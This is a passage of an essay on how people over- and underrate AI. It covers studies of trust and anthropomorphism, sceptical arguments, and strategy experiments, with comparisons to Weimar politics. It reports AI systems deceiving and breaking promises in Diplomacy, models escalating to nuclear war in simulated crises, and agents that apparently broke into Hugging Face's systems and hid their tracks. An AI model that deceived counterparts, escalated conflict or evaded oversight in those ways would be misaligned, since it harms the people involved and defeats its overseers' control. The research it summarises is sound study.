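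### Judging a machine by its answers

People who use a language model can't test it on everything, so they try a few questions and guess how well it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 standard tests of AI on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

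For most pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other, because the subjects were as unrelated as television comedy and arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then ran it on 10,000 random pairs. It predicted that a person would revise the estimate 46 per cent of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. The difficulty of the question also seemed to matter. A right answer to a simple question about colour would probably not change people's opinion of a model's chemistry, but a wrong answer might well lower it.

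When judging a human, it is reasonable to treat an easy mistake as strong evidence of low ability, because people who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones. Suppose an employer thinks a new bookkeeper is equally likely to be able or poor. Able bookkeepers get a simple sum wrong 1 time in 100, and poor ones 30 times in 100. After one wrong sum, the chance that the bookkeeper is able falls from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 30), or about 3 per cent.

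An AI system's abilities are uneven, so a simple mistake is weaker evidence against it than against a person. Suppose systems that are good at bookkeeping overall still get this sort of simple question wrong 20 per cent of the time, while poor systems get it wrong 30 per cent of the time. One mistake then lowers the chance that the system is good from 50 per cent to 20/(20 + 30), or 40 per cent. An employer who judges the system like a person will put that chance at 3 per cent and reject a system that was probably worth a longer trial.

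The same error also makes people overrate AI. Suppose able bookkeepers pass a hard accounting exam 60 times in 100 and poor ones twice. A pass then raises the chance that a person is able from 50 to about 97 per cent. An AI system may have read thousands of similar exams, so a pass can be weaker evidence of its ability. If good systems pass 90 times in 100 and poor ones 60, a pass raises the chance that a system is good from 50 to only 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and testing is needed to find out how uneven a given system is. A blunder by either a person or a system is still strong evidence about the task on which it happened. An employer is right to care about one wrong sum if it ruins a job of fifty steps.

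Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this mechanism directly. They hypothesized that people treat an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy, and its successes on tasks humans find hard, as highly informative about its overall performance. Participants in laboratory experiments did this, and it led some of them to make poor decisions about whether to use the AI. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, equally unhelpful answers reduced users' trust significantly more when they looked less like what a person would have said, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024).

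Vafa and colleagues' most surprising result concerns people overrating AI. Suppose a person counts a wrong answer as α times as bad as a right answer is good. That person should rely on a model only if its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The researchers scored eight models by how well their answers matched what people would expect of them. At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score, 0.57 out of 1. At the 99 per cent threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while the best, a small model called Alpaca, scored 0.392.

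They explain it with an example. One model can do only arithmetic. A better one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both may conclude that the better model can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems, so it makes more mistakes in use. But the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny, and the expectations came from the prediction program, not from people judging those eight models. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer odd gaps in ability. The result is decent evidence that people can trust a capable system too much, but weak evidence about how much.

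In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants also expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. They overestimated the AI's performance compared with their own. If people generally underrated AI the way Papen is supposed to have underrated Hitler, the participants would have underestimated it.

People may lose more trust in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the best-known result, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. People were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But *The Scaling Paradox* also cites newer work in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. The two findings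 can be reconciled because people saw the algorithm's errors in the 2015 experiments, and an adviser can keep sounding right when nobody points out its errors.

In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back against one* (2026), members of a British online panel took part in an auction in which everybody pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize, so rivals can drive each other to bid more than it's worth. People bid up against an opponent described as human and held back against one described as an optimising machine, whatever the opponent did. They may have held back because they respected the machine's ability, or because they saw less pride in beating it. The researchers can't tell which, because they asked about beliefs only after the last round. They also assigned the descriptions to whole sessions, which may have differed in other ways.

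### Seeing a mind that isn't there

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and rephrased the sentence, so a remark about feeling sad came back as a question about feeling sad. If it found no keyword, it asked the user, in effect, to go on. It had no information about the world. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He was appalled at how quickly sensible people began to treat it as someone who understood them, and he spent much of the rest of his career warning about this tendency.

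The secretary's story is only one anecdote, and she may have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it when they write a diary. Surveys are better evidence. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT. Most gave it at least some chance of having experiences, and people who used it more often tended to give it a higher chance. Frequent use might encourage the belief, or people who are inclined to see minds in things might enjoy chatbots more. They could be right, since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. But most of them presumably didn't base their answers on how the system works, and ChatGPT's fluent conversation would be just as persuasive if it had no mind.

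People also assume that an AI wants what they want, a mistake similar to the one Giolitti made about the Fascists. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment on economic choices, found that participants overestimated how closely the AI's decisions would match human ones. This mistake seems more dangerous than believing a chatbot has feelings, because people who make it will see less reason to check what the system does for them.

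So the two errors about machines can have the same cause, and the same user can make both in one afternoon. People judge an unfamiliar thing that talks by comparing it to other people. If it talks well, they assume it has a person's other traits too, and if it makes a mistake no competent person would make, they conclude that it's stupid.

### Do politicians and experts do better?

Nearly all of these participants were students or online volunteers. Politicians have spent their careers judging rivals and have probably learned something from it.

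The evidence on whether experience reduces this bias is mixed. In the poker experiment, more experienced players were no less prone to it, though they were students rating their own experience. Familiarity with the rival helped more. When 54 students imagined playing the trivia game, those who pictured a stranger gave themselves a 62 per cent chance of winning on easy categories and 31 per cent on hard ones, while those who pictured a friend gave themselves 56 and 45 per cent. This suggests that Hugenberg, who had dealt with Hitler for years, should have been less prone to the bias than a newcomer. In later experiments, people who competed repeatedly and got feedback also became less self-centred in their estimates, but the improvement didn't carry over to new kinds of contest. Giolitti's decades of feedback all came from opponents who played by parliamentary rules, so it may not have helped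 him judge a rival who ignored them.

Danková and Servátka's survey of earlier research finds that experts are more overconfident than beginners in some studies, while overconfidence falls with experience in others. Practice probably helps when results come quickly and clearly. A politician who helps form a government may wait months to learn whether he judged his partner correctly, and learn it only once. The research on manner probably applies better to politicians, because the people who favoured higher-class applicants had hiring experience.

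AI researchers know that language models have uneven abilities, so they should be less likely than Vafa's volunteers to write a system off for miscounting letters. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested it, and researchers' forecasts of AI progress are a more direct test of their judgement. Their knowledge seems to protect them less from seeing minds in machines. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) calls this an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical expertise. It analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. Some of this is shorthand, however, and an engineer who writes that a model "thinks" may not mean it literally.

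Experts who have seen people fooled by ELIZA, a program that merely rearranged their sentences, may also decide that fluent text is no evidence of ability. That was right about ELIZA, whose rules anyone could read, but it doesn't follow for a system whose answers can be checked and turn out to be correct.

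## Arguments for and against calling AI a tool or a pattern-matcher

People who call an AI system "just a tool" or "just a pattern-matcher" may be making a claim about what it can do, what aims it has, or how much power people have over it. The arguments for these claims are quite different.

### Critics who doubt the ability

The most famous version of the pattern-matcher view is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about other things, such as the energy large models use and the prejudices in text from the internet. They also warned that readers would mistake fluent output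 for the words of somebody who meant them, and that warning has held up well.

The argument behind the phrase comes from a thought experiment Bender and Alexander Koller published a year earlier. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

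The octopus fails partly because it has overheard only two people. Language models have read what millions of people wrote about bears and sticks, and a current chatbot gives sensible advice on fending off a bear with sticks. Bender could answer that the chatbot is only passing on the advice of people who know what a bear is. She may be right, but the islander gets the advice either way. The system then has the ability, and the remaining dispute is about what to call it.

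Bender has not softened her view as models have improved. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and treat "artificial intelligence" largely as a marketing term. They worry most about employers and governments who believe the marketing and replace teachers or social workers with something worse, which is a real danger of overrating AI.

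The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a more technical argument. In the 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, training them only on even ones, which end in 0. When he then gave them odd numbers, which end in 1, they still wrote 0 at the end. A child would have seen the rule after a few examples. Marcus has argued ever since that neural networks do well close to their training examples and badly further away, and that reliable AI will also need explicit rules. This is a good explanation of why AI systems fail unexpectedly, and he offered it long before most people had heard of language models.

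Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has argued that writing one piece at a time lets errors pile up. Suppose each piece has a probability *e* of introducing an error, and the model never corrects its errors. The chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 pieces stays right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 pieces less than 1 per cent of the time. If the model instead corrects nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and the 500-piece answer stays right about 61 per cent of the time. So LeCun's argument depends on how often models correct their own errors, which researchers can measure.

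Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, makes a narrower claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he responds to Anthropic employees who had said that the systems they were building could kill billions of people. He argues that nobody knows how to create a superintelligent machine and that simply enlarging language models "won't be nearly enough". But he thinks today's agents can cause plenty of "cyber mayhem" when companies run them recklessly, and he wants somebody to intervene. Unlike Papen, who thought little of Hitler and relaxed, Newport wants tighter supervision of the companies even though he thinks little of the claims about superintelligence. If he turned out to be wrong about the machines, his mistake would therefore do less damage than Papen's.

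### "It only predicts the next word"

Many people dismiss AI by saying, without further argument, that a language model only predicts the next word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, calls this the redescription fallacy, which is claiming that a system can't have some ability because a simpler, less flattering description of its workings is also true. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers hitting strings, and a brain can think even though it is a lot of cells firing.

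Calling AI a tool or a pattern-matcher shows that it can't do something only if there is separate evidence that such systems can't do it. Marcus provided such evidence from his networks, so he doesn't commit the fallacy of arguing from the label alone, whether or not his conclusion holds for today's models. Bender and Koller at least tried to provide some.

Millière and Buckner think that facts about a model's architecture, size and training objective are often not enough to settle what it can do. This makes sense, since an untrained model has the same architecture and size as the trained one but produces gibberish. The difference is what the model learned in training, so researchers have to study trained models.

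Such study has already weakened two sceptical arguments. The first was based on older systems, which learned badly from a handful of examples. Some researchers took this as a sign that human learning involves more than recognising patterns. But large language models turned out to learn well from a few examples. Given a few English sentences with French translations, a model will translate the next sentence.

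The other argument, related to Marcus's, was that neural networks can't combine familiar parts in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018 with simple commands. A network might learn that "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and then have to carry out combinations it had never seen. The first results were poor. According to Millière and Buckner, many later models scored well or perfectly, though often after researchers had adjusted the design or enriched the training data. The test language is also tiny, so a perfect score demonstrates much less ability than planning a negotiation would. Still, the later models did something critics had said neural networks could not do.

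Hinton goes further and argues that very good prediction requires understanding. Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, quotes him: "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated the idea with a detective novel in which the model has to supply the name after "the murderer is" on the last page. Knowing which names are common would help a little, but following the clues would help far more.

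Hinton's claim that understanding is the only way to predict well is too strong, because a model can also memorise. But memorising works only when there are few enough answers to store. There are about 8 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, and a model with a trillion internal numbers might conceivably store the answers. For ten-digit numbers there are about 80 billion billion, which no model could store, so a model that gets most of those sums right must have learned some procedure for adding. Whether that amounts to understanding addition is a separate question that hardly matters for most practical purposes.

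Andrew Gelman, a statistician, objects from his own experience. He says he often does "glorified autocomplete" in research meetings, answering colleagues with whatever their problem reminds him of, and that hard thinking feels different. This seems right about people, but it is less clear that it counts against current models, which can write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Hinton would probably reply that people are less special than they think. According to R&D World, he says that the small language model he built in 1985 was a theory of how people learn what words mean, and that today's large ones are the best available model of how people understand language, which very few linguists would claim.

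Good answers can't settle the dispute alone. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation, which would talk perfectly and think about nothing. No real machine could hold such a table, but the example shows why it helps to look inside, and researchers have begun to do so:

- In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves. The researchers found that they could read the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity so as to "flip" a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.
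- In 2025 Anthropic's researchers had one of their own models complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The word "rabbit" was already active inside the model before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

The couplet shows a small amount of planning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model picks each word with no regard for what comes later. But the plan covered only one line, the company was studying its own product, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When they asked the model how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but internally it had combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit. So a model's account of its own workings is poor evidence,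 whether it makes the model sound capable or limited.

### Critics who doubt the goals

Many of the more thoughtful critics don't dispute what the systems can do. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are best seen as a cultural and social technology rather than as intelligent agents. They group the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. A market price, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and nobody thinks the price has intentions.

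Comparing AI to bureaucracies, among other things, offers limited comfort, because a ministry has no mind but can still outlast a minister, hide things from him and wear him down. The comparison is attractive for a chatbot that answers questions. It also suits a model that summarises text more than it suits one that a company has trained, by trial and error, to complete long tasks.

Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the fear of rogue AI is contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to handle any situation but too stupid to notice that its orders have become absurd. They say a generally intelligent being would step back and question the plan. In their view, language models can't do this because they are "plot extenders" that continue a story begun by earlier text. The models never make a plan their own, so they can't be responsible for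 it.

This may be true of responsibility, but Archer and Suhendra's own example of a chess engine weakens it as reassurance. They point out that a chess engine never registers that a game is pointless, yet it beats every human alive. If a system can bargain or deceive in the same narrow way, it has strategic capability, and its inability to question its orders makes it more worrying. Archer and Suhendra say that talk of rogue machines hides the real risk, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

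Besides doubting the ability, LeCun has long said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He thinks humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals. This seems right about drives, but it doesn't answer Hinton's worry that control would be a useful subgoal for a system with almost any aim, since a system doesn't need to enjoy power to use it.

Less careful versions of these arguments circulated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects replies that its columnist, Casey Newton, received online. One was that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Another was that the system wasn't sentient and had merely learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers that a company under attack will hardly care whether the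 attacker is sentient or where it got the idea. He is right about the company, but the reply about the prompt needs a better answer. The prompt supplied the goal but not the means, and strategic capability is mostly the ability to find means.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that the thing will work as its maker intended, as they do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. The standard example is a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move by tracing the electrons, but a good player can often do it by asking what move would be best. Dennett held that this success entitles the player to say that the computer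 wants to protect its queen.

On this view, it's reasonable to treat an AI agent as a strategist if doing so predicts its moves better than the alternatives, even if we don't know whether it has a mind. An operator who tells an agent to get a high score has a better chance of anticipating that it will look for the scoring system if he asks what a clever, unscrupulous person would do than if he thinks only about next-word prediction. This is easier to say in hindsight, however.

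Dennett's test can also count against describing a model as a strategist, because the "plot extender" description yields predictions too. If that description is better, a model in a situation that reads like a thriller will act like a character in one, and changing the setting should change its behavior even if the goal and rewards stay the same. If the model is pursuing the goal, the setting should matter little. Dennett himself was not enthusiastic about artificial minds, and in 2023 he warned in *The Atlantic* against "counterfeit people", programs that pass themselves off as human.

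### Critics who trust the controls

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the most influential defenders of something like the tool view, though they don't consider themselves sceptics. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They reject treating AI as if it were a separate species.

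*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep growing fast. AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which takes products, training, new laws and reorganised workplaces. Many of the limits on its power therefore lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. A reader could accept all of this and still think AI is highly capable.

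Two of their other claims concern strategic capability directly, and their reasoning doesn't depend on what AI systems are made of. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people with simple tools already forecast nearly as well as is possible, because so much of what happens is unpredictable. If that's wrong, it's an ordinary mistaken forecast that new data can correct.

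Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Of all the claims here, this one about leverage sounds most like Papen. They partly withdrew it in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), where they admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields like hacking. They say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that control will keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest in it.

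Kapoor and Narayanan also think that events have supported part of their view, because the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from doing serious harm. This is true of the agents that somebody caught, but nobody would have counted any that hid their tracks well. Kapoor and Narayanan did notice that nobody had applied a restraint that existed on paper, which few of Hitler's partners noticed in time. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

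LeCun has a different reason for confidence. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) reports that LeCun argues researchers understand their models too well to face large, dark surprises. Wright replies that the field has been full of surprises. Nobody set out to build models that could write computer code or guess what another person was feeling, and developers refined these skills only after they appeared. This is a strong reply to the claim that researchers understand the models, but it leaves open whether a surprising system is also uncontrollable.

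Other critics distrust the people who make large claims for AI. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that companies that warn of a godlike machine while building it attract enormous investment and present themselves as the only people who can be trusted with it, while governments neglect the warehouse workers and asylum seekers whom existing systems monitor. He notes that this monitoring needs "just pattern matching at scale", a dismissive phrase that he does not find reassuring.

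O'Sullivan gives good reasons to discount what companies say about their own products, but a motive for exaggerating doesn't show that a claim is false. The Nazis also had a motive to exaggerate, and did so after the vote in Lippe. Readers who discounted their newspapers were right about the propaganda, but they learned nothing from this about how Hitler would behave in a negotiation. The popular suspicion that the Hugging Face attack was a marketing stunt seems especially weak. Platformer points out that OpenAI failed for days to notice that its models had broken into a partner's systems, and a company would be unlikely to advertise that failure.

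Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, considers rogue minds and technological utopias equally "broken metaphors" that mislead lawmakers. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to "tool" and "parrot".

### "Only a drummer"

Hitler's rivals liked to call him a drummer, a label he had used himself. In 1922 he reportedly told the conservative writer Arthur Moeller van den Bruck that he was only a drummer who would rouse the nation for a greater leader to come. By his trial in 1924 he was saying that he had not meant it modestly. Conservatives went on treating him as a drummer for years, partly because it suited them. Chatbots also tend to describe themselves as mere language models, because their developers train them to, and this is no better evidence of what they are than Hitler's description was of him.

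Both dismissals have the same form. Conservatives argued that Hitler couldn't govern because he was a "drummer", a political agitator, and drummers can't govern. Similarly, some people argue that a language model can't plan because it is a text predictor, and text predictors can't plan. Hitler was a drummer, and developers do train language models to predict text, so each argument depends on its general claim about the type. The conservatives had almost no evidence for theirs, since they had only never seen such a man in office.

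The view of AI as a pattern-matcher was better founded at first than the view of Hitler as a "drummer". It came from engineers who knew how the systems worked, whereas people called Hitler a drummer largely because of his manner and rank. Some people with poor schooling and bad manners had also been good at politics before, but no machine had ever planned anything in ordinary language, so in 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that one could. Someone who formed a low opinion then was not underrating the models of the day, or not by much. But while Hitler changed relatively little between 1931 and 1933, developers have replaced the 2021 models many times, and a person who still relies on an opinion from that year is judging a system that nobody uses any more.

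Researchers can also experiment on a model. They can run it a thousand times in the same situation, change one detail and run it again, or alter its internal workings and see what happens. Papen could not rerun January 1933 to see how Hitler would act under different conditions. People who overrate or underrate AI therefore have less of an excuse than he did.

The biggest difference between the two cases is that nobody doubted that Hitler wanted power, while people disagree about whether AI has purposes of its own. The conservatives had no real equivalent of the view that AI is a tool. The nearest thing to it in 1933 came from the left, when Kurt Schumacher called Hitler a decoration piece and expected Hugenberg to be the one who acted. Schumacher was treating Hitler as an instrument of other men's purposes, but even he knew that Hitler had purposes of his own. Neither side of the disagreement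 about AI can therefore learn much from the German case.

The claim that a system can't plan, persuade or deceive because it only predicts text would, if false, repeat the mistake of underrating extremist leaders. It infers low ability from the type of system, and these abilities affect whether people can restrain the system. Most of the other claims could be wrong without repeating that mistake. If Archer and Suhendra are wrong, people will have misunderstood an AI's relation to its goals. If Newport is wrong, he will have made a bad forecast. O'Sullivan could be right about the companies whatever the machines can do.

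The word "tool" is misleading because people slip, without noticing, from the reasonable thought that an AI agent has only the goals people give it to the assumption that it won't work around the limits they set. An agent pursuing a goal it was given can still treat a limit as an obstacle, and if it's good at finding ways to reach its goal, it may get past that limit.

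## Experiments on AI in strategy, negotiation and persuasion

Since 2022 researchers have measured how well AI systems outmaneuver opponents, mostly in games, where they can count wins and repeat the same match. Games leave out most of politics, but unlike exams, they include opponents who make their own plans.

### Diplomacy

The best-known test is Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each run a great power and try to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Before every move, the players talk privately in pairs or groups, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Armies of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs a neighbour's support to take territory, but the rules allow players to break their promises.

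Meta built a program called CICERO to play Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how CICERO combined a language model with a separate planning program. The planner inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from the board and the conversations and chose moves, and the language model then wrote messages that served the plan. In the autumn of 2022, CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people who did not know it was a program. According to Meta, it scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. These were fast games against amateurs, so the result does not show that CICERO could beat champions.

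Later researchers doubted that CICERO won by talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that it wins most games, but concludes that people were still better at persuasion. CICERO could mislead, although Meta had designed it to be largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues searched the published games for an article on AI deception and found one in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anybody moved there. Once England felt safe, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. Mussolini misled the former prime ministers in much the same way in October 1922. But CICERO was a specialised planner that used a language model to write its messages, so it was poor evidence about chatbots.

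Ordinary language models began to play the full game of Diplomacy in 2025. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games while a small model, Devstral-Small, ran the other six countries. The score was the sum of years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and the weakest of the twelve ranked models, a small one from Google, scored 29.4. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The ranking looks sensible, but the models played only against Devstral-Small, so the results don't show whether they could beat a person.

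The team also checked whether four of the models kept their promises. Two copies of another model picked out the promises in eight games each and compared them with the next set of orders. The four models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises. They broke 60 to 78 per cent of promises to attack together or support another player's move, but only 10 to 30 per cent of promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging sense of what a model gives up by keeping each promise. That may be right, but they counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so models that often wrote invalid orders must have broken some promises by accident.

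The most useful result for judging ability is the effect of changing the instructions. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 games out of 10 with plain instructions. It won 9 out of 10 with instructions that urged it to attack, described its units as "conquistadors, not castle guards", and added examples. Anyone who saw only the first ten games would have badly underrated the model, and nobody knows how it would have done with still better instructions. A poor result in such a test is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability than a good one.

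*DipLLM* (2025) reports on a language model with extra training on the game Diplomacy. The model won 22.3 per cent of its games against a pool of programs that included a version of CICERO, where an average player would win one in seven. The players could not talk to each other, so the games did not test the model's ability to negotiate.

### A game of trust, move by move

The prisoner's dilemma is much simpler. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators.

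Repetition changes this, because a player can punish a defection in the next round. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability *p*, so it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. The opponent cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for good. Always cooperating earns 3/*p* points on average. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + (1 − *p*)/*p*. When *p* is 10 per cent, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. At 25 per cent they earn 12 and 8, and at 75 per cent they earn 4 and about 5.3. So a good player cooperates against this opponent when the game will probably go on, and defects when it will probably end.

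In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments to see whether language models play like this. Most had 24 players: two copies each of ten simple programs and two language models. Each tournament had five phases, in which every player played every other. After each phase, the best scorers gained copies and the worst lost copies. The researchers told the models the rules and the chance of the game ending, and asked them to explain each choice, which produced nearly 32,000 decisions with reasons.

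One of the simple programs, Generous Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, except that it forgives one defection in ten. Google's Gemini played this program in a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round. Before the fourth round, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once. It then defected, reasoning that the match could end at any time, that it should take what points it could, and that the opponent seemed "likely to defect as well".

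This was probably a mistake. Generous Tit for Tat opens by cooperating and defects only in response to a defection. If Gemini's summary was accurate, its opponent's two defections came in rounds two and three, in response to Gemini's own in rounds one and two. Gemini had defected first and then mistook the response for hostility. Assuming Gemini also defected in round three, returning to cooperation would have earned it almost nothing in round four and 3 points in each round after that, or about 9 points over the rest of an average match. Defecting to the end would have earned between 5 and 6.

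That is one move out of thousands, and overall Gemini adapted well. The newer of the two Gemini models cooperated 85 per cent of the time when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, 77 per cent when it was 25 per cent, and only 2 per cent when it was 75 per cent. In that last tournament it grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a model of the same class, cooperated 96 per cent of the time there and had died out by the third phase, so testing only one of the two models would have been a poor guide to the other.

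Payne and Alloui-Cros take Gemini's flexibility as evidence of reasoning rather than memory. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most written-about game, so a model could have learned from its training text that players who won't meet again should defect. But GPT-4o mini had presumably seen much the same text, and it still lost. The models were small, and the researchers ran each tournament only once. When the chance of a match ending after each round was 10 per cent, the newer models' most successful opponent was a short program that guessed which of four simple rules its opponent was following.

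### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, a harder problem. Each led a nuclear superpower in a crisis with a rival. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models did not see, with 450 marking the first actual use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out war. Occasionally, the software replaced a chosen action with a harsher one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

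Deadlines changed which models won. In games without a deadline, Claude won all six of its matches against the other models, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches. When the scenario set a final turn, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight.

This happened in one game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GPT-5.2 was restrained for most of the game. On turn 17 it signalled 175, a show of nuclear readiness, and did 175. On turn 18 it signalled 350 but did 80, which is conventional fighting. On turn 19, the last, it signalled 725, a broad nuclear campaign, and did so, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced.

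Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint. But its last signal matched the action it chose, and he does not settle whether the model intended the surprise. A player that was cautious until it was about to lose would have produced the same record. There is better evidence that models misjudge each other. On the second-to-last turn of another game, Claude was far ahead and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", because GPT-5.2 had not carried out a threat. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini once wrote that its opponent's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

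Payne himself finds another result alarming. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting line, in about 7 per cent of choices. Threats didn't work well either, as opponents stepped down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. This is a reason not to let these models manage a crisis, and it is weaker evidence of skill because a strategist needs to know when to give way.

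Payne's study had only 21 games, and every opponent was another AI. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The instructions also gave the leaders characters, one of them "unpredictable", which probably explains some of Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictability as a tool. The models reasoned at length about their opponents partly because each turn required it.

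### Lying and haggling

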